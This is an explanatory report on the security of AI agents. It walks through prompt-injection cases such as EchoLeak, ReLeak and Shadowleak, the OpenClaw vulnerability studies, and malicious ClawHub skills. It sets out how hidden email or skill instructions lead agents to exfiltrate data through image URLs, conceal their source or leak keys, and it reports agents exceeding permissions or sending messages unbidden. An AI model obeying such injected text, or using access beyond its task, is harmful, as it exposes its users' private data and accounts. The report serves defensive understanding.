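# Prompt injection, supply-chain and permission risks in general-purpose AI agents

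## How AI agents work and where they can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, and uses the results to choose the next ones. A chatbot can suggest a time for a meeting, but an agent can also open the calendar, find a free hour and send the invitation. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor read and change software projects. Personal agents such as OpenClaw run continuously across a person's messages, files and accounts. Companies also build their own agents with agent frameworks such as LangChain and Langflow, which are libraries and platforms that supply the common parts.

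Agents do three useful things that attackers can exploit. They read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails and bug reports, which exposes them to prompt injection. They load components that third parties publish, which exposes them to supply-chain compromise. They also usually act with the permissions of the person who runs them, which creates the risk of excess permission.

### The agent loop

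A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a website. The software around the model, the harness, does that on the model's behalf, in a cycle:

1. The harness assembles the input. It joins the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and any relevant files or notes into one text.
2. The model processes this text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and the values to use with it.
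3. The harness checks the tool call against its rules, sometimes asks the user for approval, and runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the text, whether that is the content of a file, a web page or an error message, and passes the whole to the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call. A short question may take one turn, while a programming task may take hundreds.

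Since only the harness can act, any firm limit on an agent must be enforced by the harness or by the operating system beneath it. Approval prompts, allowlists and sandboxes are such limits. The harness also displays the final answer, and displaying it can send data out, as a case below shows.

The model retains nothing between turns. The harness resends the accumulated text each turn, so a sentence from a web page fetched on the third turn is normally still in the input on the thirtieth. Many agents also save notes for later sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt those notes and alter the agent's behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session.

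### Instructions and data in one stream

Software converts text into tokens, which are fragments of words represented as numbers, before it reaches the model. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all end up in the same sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Harnesses insert markers to show where a user's turn begins or a tool's output ends, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, the weighting is a learned tendency that sometimes fails, and no component checks who wrote a sentence before the model acts on it.

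Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. That same year, Perez and Ribeiro described direct attacks, in which someone types the hostile text straight into an application. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, credit Perez and Ribeiro with distinguishing attacks that make the model perform the attacker's task from those that make it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

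Indirect injection matters more for agents because the attacker needs no access to the system. The attacker only has to write something that the agent will later read. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the employer's screening software to approve the application.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to say something its maker forbids. Willison argues that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as merely embarrassing output and leave their users exposed.

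Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database treats that text as a value whatever it contains, so the text can't become part of the command.

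In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against comparing the two attacks. The article accepts that they look alike, since both cause data to be treated as an instruction, but argues that the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently, and a language model has no such difference to enforce. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions, mark untrusted passages or screen for suspicious text, but all of these add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. Lists of forbidden phrases work especially badly because an attacker can always reword.

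David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Willison holds a similar view, although he named prompt injection after SQL injection. Vendors of filtering products often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, but an attacker whose first email is blocked can send another. Willison says 95% is a failing grade in web security.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. The security centre worries that developers are now building language models into most applications while understanding prompt injection as poorly as they once understood SQL injection, and that they will have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

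### Three risks and how they differ

Prompt injection corrupts an agent's decisions. This can happen even when all the agent's components are genuine and working, and the harness runs every tool call as designed.

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a component the victim installs or updates, such as a software package, an editor extension, a skill (a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to learn a task) or an MCP server (a program that offers tools or data to agents). A malicious package can run its own code on installation, even if the model resists every prompt injection. A supply-chain compromise can also be a prompt injection. This is true of a poisoned skill, because skills consist largely of instructions to the model, and of an MCP server with hidden instructions in its tool descriptions.

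Excess permissions increase the harm done when something else goes wrong, though they are not an attack themselves. A successful injection achieves little if the agent can read only one folder and has no network access, but it is far worse if the agent holds the passwords to a company's servers.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as *A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*), where *M* is the model, *T* the set of tools, *E* the environment in which the tools run and *P* the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when the agent has more authority than the task requires and can use the surplus through its tools. In these terms, a prompt injection acts on *M* through its input, a supply-chain compromise typically replaces or alters something in *T* or *E*, and excess permission is the surplus in *P*.

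The separation matters in practice because a defence against one risk may do nothing about another. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the surrounding ecosystem and governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming email will not detect a malicious package. Chu's survey also found that research is very unevenly spread. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how slowly an attack unfolds, which gave 144 entries, and only nine of them concerned slow attacks on the top three layers, where the software supply chain belongs. One person did all the sorting. The search also largely left out vendors' security notices and conference talks, so practitioners may know more about these attacks than the count suggests.

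Many practitioners take their common vocabulary from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security flaws. Prompt injection is first on its list for applications built on language models. In December 2025, OWASP added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose separate entries include hijacked goals, abuse of identity and privilege, and compromised supply chains.

### Borrowed authority

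The idea that a trusted program can do harm on someone else's behalf long predates language models. In 1988, Norm Hardy named this problem the "confused deputy", using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a directory that also held the billing records. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler did not malfunction, but it had authority from one party and a request from another, with no way to determine which should govern the write.

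Programmers can fix a confused deputy by making each request carry the requester's own permissions. An agent is harder to fix because the request and the material it concerns arrive in the same stream of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends designing on that assumption. This means planning for the harm an attacker could do if given the agent's tools directly. One simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools one would give a stranger.

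Most agents instead have ambient authority, which means they run as their user and hold that user's permissions all the time, whatever the task needs. Goel gives the example of a coding agent that runs in a container with access keys stored among its settings. The agent needs to run commands to test software, and every command it runs inherits the keys. Instructions hidden in a project's documentation could then lead it to send those keys to an outside server, even though none of the programs involved has a flaw in the usual sense.

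Goel also tried this out on a small scale, with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It had tools for reading and writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting a build pipeline. Each of four scenarios ran ten times without defences:

- In 40% of runs the agent used the command line although the file tools would have been enough.
- In 90% it followed instructions planted in a project's files.
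- In every run of the remaining two scenarios it exposed secrets, once through its environment and once through pipeline scripts.

Simple defences, such as removing the secrets from the environment, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour. Ten runs of scenarios designed to provoke a failure cannot be used to estimate how often real products fail. The 40% figure is still notable because that scenario involved no attacker. The agent had a more powerful tool than the task required and sometimes used it.

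Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them blocks this route. A tool that sends messages meets the third condition, but so, less obviously, does anything that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link, because the address of the image or link can carry stolen text. These conditions cover only data theft, and an agent with no outside connection can still delete files if it follows instructions in a hostile document.

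### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025, involved all of these pieces. Microsoft had sold Copilot to businesses since November 2023, and by mid-2024 more than 10,000 of them had adopted it, according to Reddy and Gujral. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. At the time, it was a limited agent that could search for relevant material and write an answer but could not send an email on its own.

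The attack began with one email to an employee. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Microsoft's classifier for injection attempts let the email through because the text appeared to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. The email then stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it for many different questions because it covered many routine office subjects.

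When the employee next asked Copilot about one of those subjects, the harness placed the email in the model's input next to internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions, selected sensitive information from its input, and wrote that information into the web address of an image in its answer.

Microsoft had barriers at this end as well. One filter removed external links and images from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser then tried to load the image automatically, so the attack needed no click. Another rule let the page load images only from approved sites. The attacker got around it by sending the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched outside addresses on request and passed the stolen text to the attacker's server. The email also instructed Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee was unlikely to connect the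 answer with the message.

Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions, though it could send data out only through an image on a page. The chain also contained two confused deputies. The first was the Teams service, which fetched an address for someone who should not have been able to use it, much as Hardy's compiler wrote to a file for someone who should not have had access. The second was the model, which used the employee's access to internal documents on behalf of an outsider. Ravia calls the second failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent.

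Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

Sources disagree about how novel EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before it. Willison lists fourteen earlier demonstrations of data theft by injection in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others, going back to April 2023. In a note on the day EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of them. The new element was that the attack worked during ordinary use, without the victim clicking anything or pointing the assistant at the hostile text.

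### Ordinary bugs and structural weaknesses

EchoLeak involved both ordinary bugs and a structural weakness. An ordinary bug makes software behave differently from what its designers intended, and fixing it closes the hole. The link filter that missed a notation was an ordinary bug, and so was the Teams service that relayed requests to anyone's server. The structural weakness was that the product put a stranger's email and confidential documents in front of a model that may take instructions from either. This kind of weakness follows from how agents are designed to work, so it returns after individual bugs are fixed.

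Microsoft can improve the injection classifier, but an email asking a colleague to compile some files can be worded identically to one asking an AI assistant to do so.

Willison observes that vendors fixed almost all of the earlier cases promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. If the remaining weakness is structural, new routes should appear, as happened in Copilot. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that it combined a prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. SearchLeak could extract emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link.

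On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel one year on. Each again started with an email, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, and each left by a different exit:

- an image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched
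- a link inside a document that Copilot had generated, which a background process later opened
- code that Copilot ran in a sandbox with supposedly no network access.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September and the other two in mid-November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

Other companies' products have the same weakness. In the Shadowleak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, hidden instructions in an email led the agent to collect sensitive data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's address. The request carrying the data came from the service's own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might see nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

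This pattern calls for some caution because Cato sells protection for AI systems, and researchers will find more flaws in a product they examine this closely than in an obscure one. The sandbox failure was also a plain bug, and a stronger sandbox would have stopped that attack whatever the model did. But all three ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's defences against injection more than a year after EchoLeak had shown those defences to be inadequate, which is hard to explain as a series of unrelated mistakes.

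Removing the weakness itself means giving up one of Willison's three conditions, and users want all of them. Reddy and Gujral write that after EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. They acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. If outside mail were excluded, for example, it could not summarise a complaint a customer emailed that morning.

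## OpenClaw: a personal agent adopted faster than it was secured

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Unlike Copilot at the time of EchoLeak, it can run commands, edit files, control a web browser and send messages, and it works with whichever language model the user chooses. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it on 24 November 2025. By April 2026 it had about three million monthly users, and researchers had reported hundreds of flaws in it.

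### From side project to mass use

Accounts differ on the program's first name. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) and *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) say that it started as Clawdbot. According to a more detailed chronology, Steinberger published it as Warelay, then renamed it Clawdis in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. The later changes are undisputed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a trademark complaint, so Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and then to OpenClaw on 29 or 30 January.

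The project had attracted only modest attention until then. In the four days after the last renaming, it gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a public bookmark, so it measures interest more than use. According to Li and colleagues, OpenClaw had 250,829 stars on 3 March, more than any other software project on the site, and over 360,000 by late April. Much of the growth in March came from China.

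Use is harder to measure. Li and colleagues collected April figures from other publications, which reported three million monthly active users and more than 500,000 running installations in over 80 countries. They found no Fortune 500 company among OpenClaw's customers, but Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* cites a report that one in five organisations had deployed OpenClaw without their IT department's approval. Both can be true, since employees can install a free program themselves.

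The organisation behind the software grew more slowly than its user base. Steinberger was the only maintainer until January. In the first months after the renaming, the project had no security response team and did not require review of the skills that strangers published on its marketplace, ClawHub. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced a foundation to look after the project. By late April more than 1,800 people had contributed code. The foundation released version 2.0, which installed faster and had a redesigned interface, on 30 August 2026.

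Most earlier agent software required some programming. Once OpenClaw was running, people could use it through a chat window alone, which attracted many users without technical training. One of its maintainers warned on Discord that anyone who could not use a command line should not be running it.

### How a message becomes an action

A user's message passes through several parts of OpenClaw, which Suwansathit and colleagues describe from the source code:

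1. A channel adapter, one for each messaging service, receives the message. It checks the sender against an allowlist and hands the message to the gateway.
2. The gateway queues it. The gateway is the switchboard of the system: the other parts connect through it, and it is supposed to check who they are.
3. The agent runtime assembles the model's input from the message, earlier conversation, standing instructions and the text of any installed skills.
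4. The model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, returns an answer or a tool call.
5. The runtime carries out simple tool calls itself, such as reading a file. It sends others back through the gateway to a process on the user's machine, which compares each command with a list of permitted ones, looks for a stored approval and runs it.
6. The reply goes back to the user through the same channel.

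Everything here except the model is part of the harness. Commands run either in a container or directly on the computer. When they run directly, they have the full permissions of the user's account, which gives the agent ambient authority over everything the user can access. The agent can ask for approval before acting, but Trend Micro notes that users don't have to keep this step.

OpenClaw stores its long-term memory in ordinary text files. One describes the agent's personality and another holds facts it has gathered. The program loads both into the model's input at startup, so anyone who alters them influences every later session. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw also stored passwords and access keys unencrypted on the disk. OpenClaw gives skills the same trust as the owner's instructions, and it installed them without checking a signature.

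This design meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. The agent can read private files, reads messages and web pages from strangers, and can send data out.

### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They classified each by the component containing the flaw and the technique an attacker would use, and compared the code before and after selected fixes.

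A coordinated audit produced 73 of the reports by 16 February. Another 150 arrived in the last twelve days of that month, while the project was still merging fixes for the earlier ones. The remaining 247 arrived between 1 March and 15 April.

| Component | Role | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks their identity | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | Receive messages from 15 messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
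| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Passes tool calls to files, browser and other tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Confines tools in a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | Extend what the agent can do | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the model's input | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | Operating system, model provider, links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

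The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 high. Since every other component relies on it, an attacker who controls the gateway can reach all of them.

Many of the channel flaws come from the same mistake. Messaging services give each account a permanent identifier and let its owner choose a display name. Several adapters accepted either one when checking the allowlist, so a stranger who adopted a permitted contact's name could give the agent orders. In the February portion of the data, which Suwansathit and colleagues examined most closely, 13 of 35 channel advisories had this cause. The developers knew about this behaviour. For Telegram, they had written an automated test to confirm that matching by username worked. The fix reversed the test, which now confirms that such messages are blocked.

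The command policy had the most advisories in February but ranked third by April. Its flaws also share a cause, because it evaluated commands by their wording and the same command can be written in many ways.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 602 published advisories by 15 May, a month after the previous count. If both teams counted the same way, that is 132 more in thirty days, or between four and five a day, down from about twelve a day in late February.

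Zhang and colleagues recovered the faulty code for 446 of the 602. Of these flaws, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest group, with 77 flaws, let people do things they weren't authorised to do. The next largest were 31 flaws that allowed access to files outside an intended folder and 30 that let an attacker inject commands.

Li and colleagues report a much lower figure, more than 100 advisories by April, but they rely on public trackers, which evidently listed only some of the advisories the project had published.

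### Why so few advisories concern injection

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, the text that the harness passes to the model. This low count doesn't show that injection is a minor danger, because maintainers publish advisories for faults they can repair in a particular place. When a model follows an instruction on a web page, the code has often worked as written, so there is no such fault to report.

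The injection advisories that do exist are mostly about outsiders' text ending up where OpenClaw's developers had expected only plain information. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four such routes: Slack channel details, headers in an error log, names of linked resources and folder names. An attacker who could choose the wording of any of these could use it to give the agent instructions.

Injection also gives attackers a way to reach flaws in other components. A stranger usually can't make a tool call directly, but can write text that leads the model to make one. The command policy then receives what looks like a normal request from the agent, with no record that the stranger prompted it. Suwansathit and colleagues give the example of the browser tool, which had flaws in how it handled file paths. An attacker could exploit them widely only by first using injection to trigger the tool.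 The 2.3% share therefore reflects where programmers made repairs and is little guide to how attacks begin.

The fix for one of the advisories reduces the risk but does not remove it. OpenClaw lets one agent session send messages to another, and it used to store these messages as if the user had typed them. An attacker who had influenced one session could therefore direct others. The project now records where each message came from. The code that builds the agent's memory leaves out messages from other sessions, which is a firm limit. OpenClaw also adds a short note to tell the model that a message came from another session, but the model can still follow the message.

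### What users and developers reported

Injection accounts for a larger share when the evidence comes from users. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what people wrote about OpenClaw on Reddit and in the project's public GitHub issues. The researchers, at York University in Canada, gathered more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. They also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues with a security tag.

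They then labelled each report with the types of weakness it described, using a standard catalogue called CWE. This gave 521 labels of 59 types:

- Access control: 184 labels (35.3%)
- Exposure of sensitive data: 96 (18.4%)
- Injection: 87 (16.7%)
- Unsafe execution, including malicious skills: 61 (11.7%)
- Poorly protected passwords and keys: 35 (6.7%)
- Network exposure: 22 (4.2%)
- Runaway use of resources: 18 (3.5%)
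- Missing logs and safeguards: 18 (3.5%)

The injection category covers more than prompt injection. Its most frequent label is for programs that fail to check their input, and most of its GitHub issues are about that. The Reddit posts are more often about malicious emails and web pages.

Some of the reports involve no attacker. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and said it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another left an agent running overnight, and it repeated a failing task for six hours, using about two million tokens. Excess permission and weak supervision caused these problems, much as in Goel's scenario where the agent picked a more powerful tool than it needed.

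The labels record what people reported, and Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the weaknesses could be exploited. Their sample leaves out problems that companies keep private, and it may also miss many public posts. The researchers checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found no errors, but the true miss rate could still be about 1.5%. Across more than 20,000 rejected posts, that rate would mean about 300 relevant posts were missed, nearly twice as many as the researchers kept. They describe their counts as lower bounds.

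In the same discussions, users gave each other 543 pieces of advice, often suggesting limits that the product did not impose. The most common advice (27%) was to give the agent less access, for instance through an account that can propose changes to a software project but not make them. The next most common (17%) was to isolate the agent in a container or on a separate machine.

### CVE-2026-25253

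To connect to the gateway, a program must present a token, a secret string that proves it has permission. The best-known OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, exposed that token. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry, as summarised by Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, OpenClaw would accept a gateway address contained in a web link, connect to it without asking the user, and send it the token. An attacker therefore only had to persuade someone to click a prepared link to get the token, and could then control the victim's OpenClaw and run programs on the machine.

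Li and colleagues give the severity as 8.8 out of 10 but describe a different mechanism under the same vulnerability number, in which a hostile web page gets into the gateway on the visitor's own computer by guessing. The database entry is the more reliable source for what the number covers, and Li and colleagues have probably merged two flaws.

Suwansathit and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the code that handles tool calls. A tool call could make the agent connect to an outside gateway and hand over its token. Anyone with the token could then change the list of approved commands, because OpenClaw treated permission to run commands as permission to rewrite the rules about them. Each flaw was rated moderate or high when reported separately, but together they let an attacker go from a sentence the model read to full control of the computer.

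OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-25253 in version 2026.1.29. The version number suggests a January release, so a fix was available at about the time OpenClaw became popular. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues say when the project learned of the flaw, so it is unclear how long the repair took. Zheng and colleagues introduce the flaw as an example of actual breaches, but they describe only the flaw and its disclosure and identify no victim, so their evidence supports classifying it as demonstrated rather than exploited.

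People who run OpenClaw on their own machines stay vulnerable until they install the fixed version, whereas Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer at once by changing its own servers.

### How many installations were open to the internet

The gateway is meant to accept connections only from the computer it runs on. People who put OpenClaw in a container or on a rented server often opened it to the whole internet, sometimes by accident. Published counts of these installations range from hundreds to half a million, mainly because they measure different things:

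- Hundreds of administrative interfaces that leaked complete configuration files, including passwords and keys. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported these in March 2026, according to Zheng and colleagues.
- More than 900 gateways leaking keys and chats. This comes from a Reddit post quoted by Akhond and colleagues, which still calls the product Clawdbot and so may date from January.
- Tens of thousands of installations that were reachable and open to remote takeover, a figure Zhang and colleagues take from earlier research.
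- More than 500,000 installations facing the internet in late March, of which over 30,000 had material security risks and over 15,000 were open to takeover through known flaws. Li and colleagues took these numbers from press reports of live checks.

The smaller counts cover subsets of the gateways in the larger ones, because a reachable gateway may still require a token, and only some of those that don't will be leaking their configuration. The last two entries also give roughly similar figures for how many could be taken over.

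The 500,000 figure is more doubtful because Li and colleagues use it both for installations exposed to the internet and for all running installations. Both uses can be right only if nearly everyone had exposed their gateway, which is unlikely because the program by default accepts connections only from its own machine. The 15,000 figure is more informative, since it suggests that many people had not installed fixes by late March, but like the other figures, it doesn't measure break-ins.

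### Tests of OpenClaw and its variants

Several Chinese companies soon offered their own versions of OpenClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested the original and five of these on 205 cases. The cases cover 13 stages of an attack, from gathering information about a network to stealing or destroying data. The overall attack success rates were:

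- MaxClaw, from MiniMax: 16%
- OpenClaw: 19%
- ArkClaw, from Volcano Engine: 30%
- KimiClaw, from Moonshot AI: 41%
- AutoClaw, from Zhipu AI: 50%
- QClaw, from Tencent: 55%.

These figures do not rank the products fairly, because the products ran on different models. However, OpenClaw and KimiClaw both ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and attempts to spread to other machines succeeded in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on KimiClaw. Chance seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, even though the categories are small (reconnaissance had 14 cases). The gap suggests that the harness matters a great deal, as one would expect if only the harness can enforce limits.

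The cases seem to be harmful requests made directly to the agent, so they test whether it refuses a bad order from its user rather than whether it resists instructions planted in an email. Many of the successful attacks are also ambiguous. Each product's worst category was either reconnaissance or exploring the system it ran on, where the "attack" may be a request to list network connections, which an administrator might routinely make.

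OpenClaw did much worse in a test by Shan and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues summarise. Its standard defences succeeded on average only 17% of the time across 47 scenarios. Indirect injection and attempts to escape the sandbox were the hardest to stop. The two results come from different attacks, so they don't contradict each other. A single success rate for OpenClaw means little without knowing which attacks were tested.

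### Warnings, restrictions and repairs

China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC, warned that OpenClaw posed serious security risks. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and the unauthorised deletion of data. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it.

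Six authorities from other governments, including Australia's Cyber Security Centre and the US agencies CISA and NSA, issued joint guidance on AI agents as a whole, urging organisations to adopt them carefully. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw with a main work or personal account and recommended a separate virtual machine with limited credentials. By May Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally.

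The project fixed many of the reported flaws. It tightened the gateway's checks on who was connecting and began scanning skills for malware. For Telegram, it stopped matching contacts by username and supplied a tool that converts old allowlists to permanent identifiers, so that the change would not lock out legitimate contacts. Of the 180 GitHub issues in the York study, 137 were closed when the researchers collected them, though issues can be closed without being fixed.

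Earlier versions of OpenClaw passed sandbox settings straight to Docker, the program that runs containers, without checking whether they allowed an escape from the container. The fix added 691 lines and removed six, which Suwansathit and colleagues take as a sign that OpenClaw had never enforced isolation itself and had relied on Docker's defaults.

Some insecure defaults remained after the repairs. When version 2.0 came out in August, the technology news site The Register found that it still did not encrypt stored passwords and keys, and that users still had to turn on the sandbox themselves. The release also made OpenClaw easier to install for newcomers, who are the least likely to change such settings.

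### Ordinary bugs or a structural weakness?

Trend Micro argues that OpenClaw introduces no new kind of risk and only amplifies those common to all agents. It compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and rated the two about equal on most capabilities. Both choose their own steps towards a goal, and both are open to prompt injection. The main difference is that ChatGPT Agent asks before it sends an email and refuses to make bank transfers, while OpenClaw leaves such decisions to its user. Trend Micro concludes that a perfectly configured OpenClaw with every known flaw fixed would be harder to attack but still at risk. The company sells products against these risks and advertises them at the end of the article. Its comparison rates the agents' capabilities but does not test attacks on them.

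*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case based on a review of 50 papers. In its example, which resembles Goel's, hidden instructions in a bug report lead the agent to leak its developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history. The paper attributes the problem to the design rather than a faulty line of code, because a model partly steered by untrusted text controls a program with high privileges. It lists 16 other products that combine a model, tools and privileged execution, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

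Most of the OpenClaw advisories do not fit this description. A programmer could have compared permanent identifiers from the start, or refused to send a token to an unknown address. Zhang and colleagues call such flaws "ordinary software faults". They can do more harm in an agent because the faulty program has access to the user's files, passwords and command line.

The same team's results show that the faults recur. The team wrote detection rules from 229 advisories published before April and tested them on 217 later ones. One code-scanning tool, using the team's rules for it and its standard ones, caught 66% of the earlier flaws and 67% of the later ones. A second tool caught 79% and 75%. If the new flaws had been unrelated to the old ones, the rates should have fallen sharply. But the scoring was generous, because a flaw counted as caught if the tool flagged anything in a file that the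 repair had changed. When the team checked 50 warnings about the current code, only six were real.

Even if the recurrence of flaws in OpenClaw is taken at face value, one project is weak evidence about agents in general. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the display-name flaws to developers building each messaging adapter separately, and they argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13. Better organisation of OpenClaw can remove that weakness. The lack of isolation was also a choice. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative that appeared within days of OpenClaw's last renaming, runs each agent in its own container with access only to the files its user selects.

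The number of advisories also depends partly on how closely researchers look. OpenClaw was famous and its code was public, so researchers had good reason to examine it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a burst of disclosures in March may reflect this scrutiny as much as any failure of management. A company that runs a closed service can fix similar flaws on its own servers and may publish nothing. The 602 advisories therefore cannot show that OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors, or that agents have more flaws than other software of the same size and age.

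The argument that the risk is structural is much stronger for prompt injection, which accounts for few of the advisories. Fixing every flaw in the 602 advisories would still leave an agent that reads strangers' messages while holding its owner's permissions. Running the agent in a container or under an account with fewer permissions would reduce what an attacker could gain, but the model would still have to determine which text in its input to treat as instructions.

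## ClawHub: a public marketplace of agent skills

The OpenClaw project launched ClawHub, its marketplace for skills, alongside the agent. At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The security company Koi (2026) counted 2,857 skills at the start of February 2026 and over 10,700 two weeks later. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, records 67,453 by 31 May. Attackers had begun registering as publishers in late January, at about the time OpenClaw became popular.

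### What a skill contains

The main file in a skill's folder starts with a name and a short description of when to use the skill, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Claude Code introduced the format in October 2025, and Codex and Gemini CLI use it too. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.5% of 31,132 skills contained only instructions and no programs.

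Agents load skills in stages, so that a large collection does not fill the model's input:

1. The harness first gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill.
2. When a description fits the task, the agent loads the full instructions.
3. The agent opens the reference documents or runs the scripts if the instructions call for them.

Instructions alone can do harm because the agent already has the tools to carry them out. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's access keys in its answer. The skill contains no suspicious code. The agent reads the keys with its own file tool and discloses them in its reply.

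Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a ClawHub skill that offered advice on banks and brokers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the links in that list, which carried the publisher's referral codes. The publisher could edit the list at any time, changing what the agent recommended on every machine with the skill installed.

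A hostile email works only if the model treats its text as an instruction. This is more likely with a malicious skill, because users install skills for the agent to follow. Users also tend to approve a skill as a whole without reading it, and it can then read files, download programs and open network connections. In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated the danger with a skill that was presented as a GIF maker but silently downloaded ransomware.

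### What a scanner can check

A software package is mostly code. A scanner can compare its files with known malware, search the code for dangerous functions, or install the package in a sandbox and watch what it does. These methods also work on the scripts in a skill.

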